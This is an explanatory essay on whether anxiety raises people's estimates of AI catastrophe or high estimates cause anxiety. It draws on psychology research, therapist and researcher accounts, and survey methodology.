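# Whether distress causes high AI catastrophe estimates or high estimates cause distress

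## Three explanations for one correlation

A catastrophe estimate is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence (AI) causing human extinction or similarly severe and permanent harm. People in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such harm, often call it p(doom). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has put his below 0.01%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts his above 95%. When the research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

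Some people with high estimates are also anxious or in low mood, and surveys about other feared threats, such as epidemics, find a similar pairing. Three explanations fit this correlation. The emotion-first explanation is that distress raises the estimate. The belief-first explanation is that a high estimate causes distress, however the person reached it. The selection explanation is that anxious people are more likely to enter AI safety, where high estimates are common, so anxiety and high estimates occur together without either causing the other.

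The cause of a belief does not settle whether it is true. Proof that anxiety had raised someone's estimate would be a reason to re-examine how they reached it, but would not be evidence about AI. Low estimates can have emotional causes too. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001), a review of research on emotion and decisions, cites numerous studies in which people in good moods made optimistic judgements and people in bad moods made pessimistic ones.

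### The estimate and the distress

Distress and catastrophe estimates are both harder to measure than they sound. In 2023, Paul Christiano, a former head of research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, and about a 20% chance that building it would cause human extinction. Either number could be reported as his p(doom). Two people with the same beliefs can therefore report different numbers unless a survey specifies the outcome and the period.

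Distress here means anxiety, low mood or hopelessness, and researchers have to measure it separately from any belief about AI. State anxiety is how anxious a person is now or has been in recent days. Trait anxiety is a lasting tendency to feel anxious, close to the personality trait that psychologists call neuroticism. *Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk* describes state anxiety as short-lived emotional episodes, and trait anxiety as the disposition to have them more often than other people or over a wider range of things. Suppose two friends are each so worried about a medical test result that they sleep badly the night before. Both are high in state anxiety. After the results come back clear, one is cheerful for the rest of the month, while the other, who is high in trait anxiety, is worrying within days about her boiler and then about her daughter's drive home.

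The warning to measure estimates and distress separately comes from research on the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. *Risk Perception and Anxiety Regarding Radiation* (Takebayashi, Lyamzina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed studies that asked residents of Japan about radiation after the accident. The most common instrument, used in 54% of the studies, was a single question about how anxious the person was about radiation. A high answer could come from someone who thinks harm is likely, someone who feels afraid but thinks harm is unlikely, or someone who is anxious about most things. "How worried are you about AI catastrophe?" has the same problem. Measuring hopelessness needs particular care, because a person who has calmly concluded that AI will probably end civilisation may well agree that the future looks dark, and would then score as hopeless because of that belief alone.

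### Emotion first

According to *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006), people deal with danger through both deliberate, logical analysis of the evidence and instinctive feeling. Psychologists call reliance on feeling the affect heuristic. In the risk-as-feelings account of Loewenstein and colleagues, fear and dread depend partly on things that have little to do with probability, such as how vividly a person can picture an outcome and how close it seems. Those feelings then influence how the person judges the risk.

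Ines, an invented AI safety researcher, estimates a 15% chance of AI catastrophe. Then her father falls ill and she becomes anxious. The psychologist Michael Eysenck proposed that highly anxious people look towards threats before anything else and read ambiguous situations as threatening, and Loewenstein and colleagues list several studies that support this. When Ines reads an evaluation of a new AI system with nine reassuring results and one odd one, she focuses on the odd one. Later, when a colleague asks for her p(doom), she easily remembers the odd results, and people tend to judge an event more likely when examples of it come easily to mind (the availability heuristic). The question also fills her with dread, which she takes as information about AI, although much of it comes from her father's illness. She answers 40%, while a calm colleague who had read the same material would still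 say 15%.

Loewenstein and colleagues discuss the affect-as-information hypothesis, which holds that a feeling influences a judgement when the person experiences it as a reaction to the thing they are judging. Once they trace the feeling to an irrelevant source, its influence shrinks or vanishes. So if Ines noticed that she was mostly frightened for her father, her estimate should fall somewhat.

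Experiments on ordinary risks support parts of this sequence. In work by Johnson and Tversky that the same review describes, people who read sad newspaper articles gave higher risk estimates for causes of death such as floods and disease than people who read happy ones. The kind of bad feeling also seems to matter. Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) found that fearful people gave pessimistic risk estimates while angry people gave optimistic ones, both when the emotion occurred naturally and when the experimenters induced it. That contrast is now less secure. Lu, Efendic and Feldman's *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments* repeated three of the experiments with 780 Americans online, and Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviewed the study, titled its recommendation *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*.

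*Risky therefore not beneficial* (2021) repeated an older experiment and again found that people who judged a technology riskier judged it less beneficial. A dangerous technology can still be useful, so the pattern suggests that one overall feeling drives both judgements. The replication also found signs that the pattern can depend on a person's incidental mood. An AI safety researcher who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and potentially of enormous benefit doesn't fit the pattern, which is some reason to doubt that feeling alone produced the researcher's risk estimate. None of these experiments studied AI safety researchers.

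### Belief first

Appraisal theory holds that emotions follow from judgements about whether an event threatens something the person cares about, how certain the event is, and whether anyone can do anything about it. Loewenstein and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that judgements give rise to feelings, but psychologists still argue about which judgements go with which emotions.

A second invented researcher, Paul, is a calm man who also starts at 15%. He spends a winter on the problem of how people could check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, decides that nobody has a good answer, and raises his estimate to 40%. For some weeks the new estimate doesn't trouble him. Then he thinks about what it means for his own life, including his children. He can think of very little to do about it, and he starts to sleep badly. On this theory, if he had thought his own project might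 lower the risk, he would have appraised the same probability differently and might have felt determined instead of hopeless.

Zhao, Ye and Ma (2021), in *Positive Information of COVID-19 and Anxiety*, apply the same chain to COVID-19, in which people take in information about a danger, use it to judge how severe the danger is, and then feel accordingly. The idea also has a long history in clinical psychology. *Evaluating Perceived Probability of Threat-Relevant Outcomes and Temporal Orientation in Flying Phobia* draws on established cognitive behavioural theory, which holds that overestimating a threat contributes directly to the anxiety a person feels when facing it. Booth, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric properties of the Probability Bias Measure*, cite theorists of social anxiety who treat inflated probability estimates as a cause of symptoms, and evidence that pessimistic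 expectations predict later depressive symptoms.

The belief-first explanation doesn't require the belief to be well founded. The nervous flyer's belief about crashes is wrong, but it still frightens him. Someone who adopted a 40% estimate from a podcast and then lay awake worrying would fit the explanation as well as Paul does.

### Selection

The selection explanation combines two processes that are easy to confuse. First, anxious people enter AI safety more often than calm people do. That alone would give the field a larger share of anxious people without changing anyone's estimate. Second, the field raises the estimate of everyone who joins, anxious or calm, through its reading lists, its arguments and the estimates of respected colleagues.

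Deference to colleagues can change an estimate substantially. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, has said that his independent impression is above 50%, but that he lowers it to 10–20% to account for what other people think. In a group where most members say 50%, the same habit would raise a newcomer's estimate, whatever the newcomer's temperament.

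Suppose someone now surveys AI safety researchers and accountants together. The AI safety researchers are more anxious and give higher estimates, so anxiety correlates with the estimates across the whole sample. The size of the correlation depends on how strongly anxiety affects who enters the field. Among the AI safety researchers alone, the correlation disappears, because the calm members' estimates have risen as much as the anxious members' have. If the correlation persisted within the field, this kind of selection could not fully explain it.

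People may also join because their estimates are already high. Whether that counts as selection in the sense used here depends on where the estimates came from. If anxiety had raised them before the person applied for a job, the emotion-first explanation would be correct.

### Feedback loops and common causes

The emotion-first and belief-first explanations can both be true of one person. In the model in *Risk as Feelings*, judgement and feeling influence each other, which creates a feedback loop. In an invented example, each extra point on an anxiety questionnaire raises a person's estimate by 2 percentage points, and each extra percentage point on the estimate adds 0.2 points of anxiety. If a family illness adds 5 points of anxiety, the estimate rises by 10 percentage points, which adds 2 points of anxiety, which raises the estimate by another 4 percentage points, and so on. Each round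 is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 times the size of the one before, so anxiety ends up 5 / (1 − 0.4), or about 8.3, points higher, and the estimate about 17 percentage points higher. If that product were 1 or more, the increases would never shrink, and neither anxiety nor the estimate would settle.

An argument that directly added 10 percentage points to the estimate would start the same loop. The estimate would again end up about 17 points higher, but anxiety would rise by only about 3.3. We therefore can't tell from a loop whether anxiety or the estimate rose first. For someone already in one, that may matter less than which of the two is easier to change.

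A common cause is a third factor that affects both distress and the estimate, each by a separate route. The Fukushima accident is a likely example. In the review by Takebayashi and colleagues, fear of radiation was higher among people who had evacuated, whose homes were damaged, or who had lost a relative, a job or income. Losses like these can make people miserable whatever they believe about radiation, and living through the accident can also change what they believe. In AI safety, the obvious candidates are alarming news and insecure work. Alarming news is a common cause only if it leads to distress by some route other than the estimate. If a report of an accident raises someone's estimate and the higher estimate then frightens them, the belief-first explanation applies. Likewise, insecure work has to affect the estimate by some route other than distress. A researcher who loses a grant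 might be distressed about paying rent and separately raise their estimate because they conclude that nobody will fund enough safety work.

### Why one measurement cannot separate them

Ines and Paul both fill in a survey that includes the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. Each scores 12 and gives a catastrophe estimate of 40%. Their results are identical, although Ines's fear raised her estimate and Paul's estimate frightened him. A lifelong worrier who joined the field at 5% and drifted to 40% along with everybody around her could also have the same results. An analyst with a year of earlier measurements could have told the three apart, because Ines's anxiety rose before her estimate, Paul's estimate rose before his anxiety, and the worrier's anxiety was high and flat throughout.

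Surveying more people would not show which variable causes the other, because a correlation has no direction. When both variables are in standard units, the slope for predicting the estimate from anxiety equals the slope for predicting anxiety from the estimate. Two surveys from the first year of COVID-19 assumed opposite directions, each based on its own hypothesis. Monge-Rodríguez, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological Factors Affecting Risk Perception of COVID-19*, questioned 1,594 people in Peru and China, found a correlation of 0.31 between anxiety and perceived risk, and treated anxiety as the predictor. Zhao and colleagues questioned 3,341 Chinese college students, found a correlation of 0.28, and treated perceived risk as the predictor. Neither team measured a bare probability. The Peru–China risk scale included concern about the virus, which overlaps with anxiety, and the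 students' scale asked how familiar and controllable the epidemic seemed. Takebayashi and colleagues had the same problem with direction when they reviewed research on radiation fear. They sorted findings into causes and effects of the fear according to each study's design, and warned that the sorting "may not reflect actual causality".

### Five tests

The three explanations predict different results when researchers follow people over time, change one of the two variables, or ask about other risks. The table presents each explanation as if it alone accounted for the correlation.

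| Test | Emotion-first | Belief-first | Selection | Which two agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes first within a person? | Distress, then the estimate | The estimate, then distress | No regular order | None |
| Do calm people in the field also give high estimates? | Seldom | Seldom | Yes, as high as their anxious colleagues | Emotion-first and belief-first |
| What happens to the estimate when treatment lowers distress? | It falls | No change | No change | Belief-first and selection |
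| What happens to distress when an argument lowers the estimate? | No change | It falls | No change | Emotion-first and selection |
| Are estimates of unrelated risks raised too, compared with outsiders' estimates? | Yes | No | Probably, since the entrants were anxious already | Emotion-first and selection |

Only the order of change can separate all three explanations on its own, but the treatment and argument tests can do so together. If treatment lowers the estimate and argument doesn't change distress, the emotion-first explanation fits. If argument changes distress and treatment doesn't change the estimate, belief-first fits. No effect in either direction fits selection, and effects in both directions would mean a feedback loop. A common cause would also produce no effect in either direction, but distress and estimates would rise together after the bad news or the lost contract, whereas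 selection would leave a stable difference between people.

One calm researcher with a high estimate is no objection to the belief-first explanation, though a field full of them would be. Loewenstein and colleagues report that feelings about a risk respond very little to changes in its probability. Many people fear flying while knowing that a crash is highly unlikely, and hardly fear car accidents, which are more likely. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% may sleep soundly because the catastrophe feels abstract.

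Estimates of unrelated risks are even harder to interpret. Some evidence suggests that distress affects judgement broadly. Booth and colleagues asked 228 Turkish university students how likely various misfortunes were to happen to them. For the 12 negative events kept in the final questionnaire, the ratings correlated 0.64 with depressive symptoms and 0.52 with anxious symptoms. These correlations are slightly inflated, because the team chose the 12 events partly for their correlation with symptoms. The team also used verbal answers such as "might happen to me", because earlier work had found a weaker link when people answer in numbers. A catastrophe estimate is a number, and it concerns everyone, so the students' results may overstate the effect of distress on it. Even a clear positive result would not show what caused the distress. If Paul's new fear about AI also made him gloomier about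 plane crashes, he would look like Ines.

A negative result can also mislead. In *An investigation of whether patients with post-traumatic stress disorder overestimate the probability*, White, McManus and Ehlers (2008) compared 43 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), 29 patients with other anxiety disorders and 35 non-patients. Before treatment, the patients with PTSD overestimated the probability of traumatic events relative to the non-patients, but not the probability of negative events in general. Distress can evidently accompany inflated estimates for one kind of event and ordinary estimates for others. A researcher who was anxious specifically about AI might therefore raise only her AI estimate, and this test could not distinguish her from a colleague persuaded by the arguments.

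## What individuals and therapists report

The order of change is the only one of the five tests that people can try on themselves, by remembering whether the fear or the belief came first. Several people have described this in public, and therapists have talked about their clients. Hardly anyone gives a numerical estimate of catastrophe, so most of these accounts connect distress only with a belief that AI is dangerous.

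### Fear after reading about AI

An AI safety researcher said online that they had trouble sleeping when they read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about threats to humanity's survival, before bed. Their girlfriend had to point out that the book might be the reason. They stopped reading it and slept well again.

The researcher's insomnia began after the reading, which fits the view that high estimates cause distress. But it ended when the researcher put the book down, even though the researcher still seems to have believed that human-level AI might be only a few years away and that this made safety research urgent. This suggests that the belief alone was not enough to cause the insomnia. The more likely cause is what the researcher was picturing just before trying to sleep, since fear depends heavily on how vividly a person imagines a danger. The case therefore supports a narrower claim,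 that dwelling on catastrophe can cause distress whether or not the estimate changes.

Therapists report something similar among their clients. In CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026), Jenny and Justin Matthews, married therapists who treat anxiety, said that more of their clients now felt anxious about AI. They spoke in September 2026, the month Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. That October, The New York Times interviewed other therapists, including Candice Thompson, who works in Silicon Valley. She told the newspaper that she had "never seen an existential threat like this", according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*.

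Asharq Al-Awsat's *«اكتئاب الذكاء الاصطناعي» يتسرب إلى عيادات العلاج النفسي*, an Arabic translation of the New York Times article, includes a rough count. Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies the psychological effects of technology, asked a workshop of psychologists in Oregon whether their clients raised existential fears about AI, and about half said yes. The share of clients who raised these fears could be much lower, because a therapist with only one such client could also say yes. If each therapist saw 25 clients, and each client had a 2.7% chance of raising the subject, about half the therapists would have heard it at least once.

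Many of these clients fear something other than catastrophe, and a person could be miserable about it while putting the chance of extinction at 1%. Justin Matthews thought much of the anxiety came from uncertainty about jobs. Wood's clients grieve over how fast and irreversibly life is changing, and many people ask what value they still have when AI does work that people used to do. Some clients of Yuxin Sun, a psychologist in Seattle, are software engineers who feel they have lost the most interesting part of their work. In Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness*, the Irish psychologist Elaine Ryan recalls people asking her, "Where do I fit now?"

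None of these therapists describes a client whose anxiety rose after their estimate did. Some clients may have been anxious all along and only later begun to worry about AI. In a survey that CBS News cites, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026. With a change that large, therapists would hear more about AI even if their clients were no more anxious overall.

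### An existing disorder

The case that comes closest to distress causing a high estimate is that of a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire whom the New York Times interviewed. She has obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which causes recurring unwanted thoughts and an urge to respond to them, which can mean thinking about them more. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, she said her mind tricks her into believing constant thinking will somehow keep her safe. For several days she thought about AI almost nonstop.

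She already had the disorder, but news set off this episode. She had just seen the latest predictions of doom and learned that people use AI image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. She gave no probability, so we can't tell whether the rumination raised her estimate. It may only have kept AI on her mind, in which case the explanation that distress raises estimates doesn't apply to her.

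A disorder can also affect how much distress a belief causes. The New York Times article suggested that people with a diagnosis such as generalised anxiety may feel distress about AI more intensely. Suppose two people read the same forecast and both estimate a 20% chance of catastrophe. One is uneasy for an evening, while the other, who has an anxiety disorder, hardly sleeps for a week. The belief caused the distress in both, and the disorder made it worse in one. A survey would show more distress in the person with the disorder, even though anxiety had not raised either person's estimate.

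The woman's therapist helped her break the cycle by reminding her that some things are outside her control and that worrying about them would not help. This fits slightly awkwardly with appraisal theory, which holds that feeling unable to act makes a threat more distressing. Two people in the same article describe this effect. The sociologist Sherry Turkle compared distress about AI to depression over climate change, in which any action can seem futile, and Sun traced her clients' dread partly to a sense of having lost control. Perhaps the woman felt better because she stopped treating rumination as a way to protect her family. She does still take action, using an app to ask elected officials for stronger safeguards on AI.

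### Searching for reassurance

In 2023, a content writer who described herself as prone to existential anxiety posted an unusually detailed account of how she came to fear AI. After trying ChatGPT, she began to worry about her job. Her employer promised to keep relying on human writers "for now", but this did not comfort her much. When she decided to learn about AI, she first found an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. She had been wondering whether AI would take her job, and now she wondered whether it would kill her. She then looked for a less bleak view but found Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic than Hinton.

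She then spent a month looking for a moderate expert consensus, and by the time she wrote the post she was using every free moment to look up the p(doom) of anyone who sounded credible. She kept searching even after finding some reassuring estimates, including a median of around 5% in a survey of machine learning researchers and a risk below 1% from people with strong forecasting records in a forecasting tournament.

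Clinicians see this pattern with other fears. In The Straits Times' *Your chatbot isn't a therapist*, doctors at an academic medical centre explain that when someone worried about a symptom repeatedly asks a chatbot about it, each calm answer can relieve the anxiety briefly and strengthen the urge to ask again. Justin Matthews gives his clients advice that would have applied to the content writer, which is to go ahead and research AI if they are curious but to resist if they are doing it out of fear.

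Her account fits a feedback loop. Alarming claims frightened her, and the fear sent her looking for more information, where she found more alarming claims. Anxiety affected how much she read, and probably whom she read, since the most alarming voices were easy to find, whereas in the earlier example it affected how Ines interpreted the evidence. But the writer never settled on a high estimate. She wrote that she had no idea what to believe, and compared the experience to getting diagnoses from about 30 different doctors. Much of her distress seems to have come from not knowing, which a single number on a survey would not show.

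### Stress leave and resignations

The accounts closest to AI safety researchers come from a Financial Times report of September 2026 on the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, including unreleased ones. According to the Ukrainian outlet Babel, several employees had to take sick leave because of stress and were receiving psychological help. Four other people told the Financial Times that tight testing deadlines were affecting staff. According to a Russian summary, Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, the report also attributes the stress to fear of how quickly AI was spreading and improving.

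Fear about what AI can do fits the belief-first explanation. So does a former employee's remark, relayed by Babel, that the latest jump in capabilities especially worried specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry. These specialists presumably understand the dangers in their own fields best, though they may also have had the most testing to do.

Deadlines can exhaust people who have no particular view about AI. They can also cause both distress and high catastrophe estimates. Kommersant argues that rushed schedules burn out testers and make the testing worse. A tester who worked through three weekends might be exhausted, and might separately raise her estimate because she concluded that dangerous behaviour was getting past the tests.

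A former employee told the Financial Times that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can lead to a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. An employee's distress could therefore come from someone else's belief. For example, an employee with a 2% estimate would still suffer under a manager who thought the world was about to end and expected everyone to work as if it were.

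Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have publicly described similar strain. In The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026), Coxon says people still at Anthropic are frightened too. He said on the BBC that failing to slow AI development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term. The high estimate and the fear appear together here, but he was speaking for his colleagues, and his remarks don't show which came first for them.

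The New Indian Express' *AI insiders warn of existential risks and human cost* quotes two other people whose accounts are just as hard to classify. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a letter in which he named several world crises besides AI and described how hard it was to let values govern actions at work. Hieu Pham, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing." He may have accepted the argument long before he felt anything about it, or the feeling may have convinced him. He also asked what would be left for humans to do, so he may have been thinking more about a loss of purpose than about extinction.

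### What a case can show

One good case is enough to show that a pathway exists. The researcher who read *The Precipice* in bed became distressed afterward, then felt better while still thinking AI is dangerous. The woman with OCD also felt better and still wanted stronger safeguards, although she may have wanted them as much to stop fake sexual images as to prevent extinction. Neither gave an estimate before and after, so small changes in belief could have gone unnoticed. Still, the cases are evidence against the idea that people who expect catastrophe must stay miserable until they change their minds.

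It is harder to show what caused a recovery. People tend to see a therapist or give up a habit when they feel worst, and many bad weeks end by themselves. The researcher could have checked by reading the book again for a week and then stopping. If their sleep had worsened during that week and improved afterward, coincidence would be a much weaker explanation.

Such cases can't show how common a pathway is, however many are collected, because they come mostly from people whose beliefs about AI distress them. A researcher who puts the risk at 40% and sleeps soundly has no reason to see a therapist about it, and a reporter writing about AI anxiety has no reason to interview that researcher.

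Accounts like these provide little evidence about the selection explanation. An AI safety researcher might say that she has been anxious since childhood, but the selection explanation is about how people who enter the field differ from those who don't, and one person's story can't show that difference.

### Why remembered order is unreliable

Most people would rather say that looking at the evidence frightened them than that fear made the evidence look worse, because the first explanation makes their fear sound like good judgement. Someone who campaigns to slow AI down has another reason to prefer it, because opponents could use the second explanation to dismiss the argument.

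People can also be honestly mistaken about which came first. Ines mistook dread about her father for a reaction to AI, so she would say that AI had frightened her, and her case would seem belief-first. First-hand accounts therefore probably undercount emotion-first cases, except among people who have learned to distrust their own alarm. The woman with OCD could describe how her mind misleads her, and the content writer mentioned years of getting worked up over worst-case scenarios.

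People also make the opposite mistake. The researcher who couldn't sleep didn't suspect the book, and without the girlfriend's remark might have blamed ordinary stress. Slow changes are especially hard to date, and someone whose estimate drifted from 5% to 40% over three years may remember always being worried.

The people who speak publicly are also unusual. Coxon had resigned and wanted AI development to slow down, so he had good reason to talk about fear. Someone equally frightened who wanted to keep her job might have said nothing. Dated records, such as an old message giving a p(doom) and an anxiety questionnaire from a doctor's visit, would be better evidence than memory, but none of these accounts includes both.

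## Surveys taken at one point in time

A survey taken at one point in time can show whether distress and catastrophe estimates are correlated and how strongly, which has to be established before anyone can explain what causes the correlation. To do this, the survey must measure distress and the estimate separately, and most surveys about AI don't.

### Neuroticism and views of AI

The closest attempt among the general public is Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, published in the Journal of Technology in Behavioral Science. In June 2023 they questioned 402 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, one randomly chosen group first spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot, and the other went straight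 to the questions. Everyone completed the researchers' own scale of attitudes to AI, a ten-item personality test, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and questionnaires on self-esteem and social competence.

Most participants disagreed with the bleakest statements about AI. Those who scored higher on neuroticism or loneliness took a less favourable view of its large-scale impact. The abstract gives the direction of these links but not their size. They could be weak, because in a sample of 402 a correlation of only 0.10 is statistically significant. At that size, differences in neuroticism would account for about 1% of the variation in people's views. The personality test also has only ten items for five traits, so each person's neuroticism score depends on two answers. Such a crude measure tends to make a real correlation look weaker than it is.

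Other surveys suggest the link is modest. Psychologists who developed a 16-item scale of attitudes to AI found that both positive and negative attitudes were only weakly related to psychological distress. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, a survey of Chinese medical students that used the same short personality test, found that each extra point of neuroticism was associated with an increase of 0.05 in concern about data privacy and security (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.09). The researchers tested five traits against several attitudes, so a link this small could be due to chance. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* found that Saudi students who scored high on neuroticism held more negative than positive attitudes, which the researchers thought might reflect fear of losing jobs to machines. Students who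 dislike AI for that reason could still put the chance of human extinction near zero.

If the link in the US sample is real, temperament most likely influences opinion rather than the reverse. Neuroticism is a lasting trait, and in June 2023 ChatGPT had been public for only about seven months. Few participants can have become neurotic because of their views on AI, especially since most weren't very worried about it. This would support the emotion-first explanation, at least among ordinary Americans, but the scale didn't measure what people believed.

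### Worry built into the question

The abstract describes p(doom) as the probability that AI will take over the world. But the statements on the scale include "I worry that AI will take over the world" and "I worry that AI is very bad", and neither is an estimate of probability. To agree with the first, a person has to both think a takeover is possible and worry about it.

Two sisters might both put the chance of an AI takeover at 5%. One worries about most things, so she agrees with the statement. The other thinks 5% is low enough to ignore, so she disagrees. The scale would give the first sister a higher p(doom), although their estimates are identical. It could also make a calm researcher with a 40% estimate look like an optimist, because she might truthfully answer that she doesn't worry about it. This second error matters a great deal here because the selection explanation predicts that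 the field contains many people like her.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much correlation this fault can produce. Suppose that a person's answer to a worry item depends on what they believe about AI, on how anxious they are in general, and on chance:

answer = belief + 0.5 × anxiety + chance

Suppose also that belief, anxiety and chance are unrelated and that each has a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the answers is then 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25, so their standard deviation is 1.5, and the correlation between answers and anxiety is 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.33. A researcher who treated the answers as beliefs would report a moderate correlation between anxiety and belief, although the true correlation is zero. The two COVID-19 surveys described earlier found correlations of about this size.

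We should therefore expect anxiety to correlate with a worry item under all three explanations, and also if anxiety and catastrophe estimates are unrelated. The single question about radiation anxiety after Fukushima has the same fault.

People's worry about AI does not always match what they expect it to do. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) reports a survey of the public in eight countries. The researchers sorted people's comments about AI by the feelings they expressed, and compared those feelings with the effects the same people expected AI to have on society. Of the 2,129 respondents who expressed worry, 13% thought AI would be mostly good for society. A question about worry alone would probably have misclassified them. The researchers concluded that neither feelings nor expectations fully explained the other, and that surveys should measure both.

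A numerical question avoids the problem of wording. According to the encyclopedia article *P(doom)*, the 2023 survey of AI researchers asked how probable it was that advances in AI would, within a century, drive humanity extinct or disempower it just as severely and permanently. The question doesn't mention the respondent's feelings, so both sisters could answer 5%.

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If he is right, anxious people may well give higher numbers. But that would be the effect the emotion-first explanation predicts, in which anxiety changes the estimate itself, whereas anxiety raises the score on a worry item even when the estimate stays the same.

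Asking for numerical estimates creates some smaller problems. Someone with no idea what to believe, like the content writer, may answer 50% for lack of a better answer. Estimates also vary widely. Axios lists the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99% and Elon Musk at around 20%, and LeCun's figure is below 0.01%. An estimate of 1% is less than one percentage point above an estimate of 0.01%, but it is a hundred times as large and might feel very different to live with. An analyst has to choose whether to compare percentage points or ratios, and that choice could affect the correlation with distress.

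### Anxiety about AI and anxiety in general

The label "AI anxiety" causes a similar confusion about the other variable in the correlation. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024 through mailing lists, social media and printed questionnaires. Their "general AI anxiety" scale, one of nine, measures unease about the presence and progress of AI. None of the nine measures how anxious or low a person feels about life as a whole.

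Their survey includes three items on "cybernetic revolt", which is close to a fear of catastrophe and covers machines acting autonomously or dominating humans. However, the strongest predictors of general AI anxiety were "technoparanoia", which covers surveillance, control and misuse, and a sense that society overlooks the risks of AI. The results show that people who fear one thing about AI tend to fear others. The researchers conclude that psychological dispositions and experience with technology drive AI anxiety more than demographics do, but the dispositions they measured are themselves attitudes to technology. A person who sleeps well and enjoys work but thinks companies will misuse AI could score high on several of the scales.

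People who used AI were also slightly more anxious about it than people who didn't, by 0.17 to 0.29 standard deviations on three of the scales. Using AI may persuade people that it is powerful, or people who are uneasy about it may try it to find out what they are facing, and a survey taken once can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some researchers try to infer the direction of cause from such data with a statistical model. Hanel, Lins de Holanda Coelho and Monteiro tested a model in which fear and other feelings affect the consequences people expect from AI, and those expectations then affect their attitudes. The model fitted well, with two standard indices of fit at 0.99, where 1 is close to perfect. But a good fit can't show which way the effects run, so this result doesn't establish the emotion-first explanation.

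A simplified version shows why. Suppose fear correlates 0.5 with expecting bad consequences, and expecting bad consequences correlates 0.6 with disliking AI. If fear leads to dislike only through the expected consequences, fear and dislike should correlate 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If instead disliking AI leads people to expect bad consequences, and those expectations frighten them, the predicted correlation is still 0.30. Any data that fit the first model will fit the second equally well, so only information from outside the survey, such as which came first, can favour one of them.

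### Distress among people who work on global problems

Surveys of the general public provide little information about people whose careers focus on catastrophic risk. The largest recent source of figures on them is a survey by Clearer Thinking, which the entrepreneur Spencer Greenberg founded to study and teach psychological techniques. Greenberg discussed the results with Luisa Rodriguez in June 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address large global problems.

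The median respondent reported six psychological challenges. Difficulty switching off from work was the most common, at 68%, followed by imposter syndrome (the secret fear of not being good enough for one's job) at 60%, burnout at 59%, guilt at 56%, and anxiety or worry at 54%. Loneliness or isolation affected 32%, hopelessness or depression 29%, and fear of death 22%. Just over half said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Even so, Greenberg said very few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

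The survey covered a much broader group than AI safety workers, though people have cited these as figures for AI safety. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It invited anyone who worked, or had once worked, on existential risk, AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health or similar problems. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45 and with less than ten years in their field. One online post applied the results to AI safety by assuming that its workers resemble the other respondents, an assumption its author said they hadn't checked.

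The invitation also said that the survey was about psychological challenges, so people who had some were more likely to open it. Suppose 1,000 people saw the invitation and 300 of them were struggling. If 12% of those 300 and 4% of the others responded, 36 of the 64 responses would come from people who were struggling. The measured rate would be 56%, when the true rate was 30%. Inviting former workers was sensible, because a survey of current staff misses everyone whose distress made them leave, which makes the measured rate too low.

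With 80 respondents, the figures would be rough even if the sample were random. The 29% for hopelessness or depression would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

The basic questions Greenberg describes are about whether people have psychological challenges in their work, the size and kind of these challenges, and what has helped. None is about how likely the respondent thinks a catastrophe is. The survey can therefore suggest that distress is common, but it can't show whether respondents with higher estimates are more distressed.

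The kinds of distress respondents reported are weak evidence against high estimates being the cause. Hopelessness and fear of death, which seem the most natural responses to expecting the end of humanity, were far less common than trouble switching off from work and imposter syndrome, which occur in many demanding jobs. One respondent saw no end to the world's need for help and wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough". That thought could also torment someone who campaigns against factory farming and has never considered AI. The evidence is weak because a person who thinks AI may kill everyone within ten years has an unusually good reason to find it hard to stop working at the end of the day.

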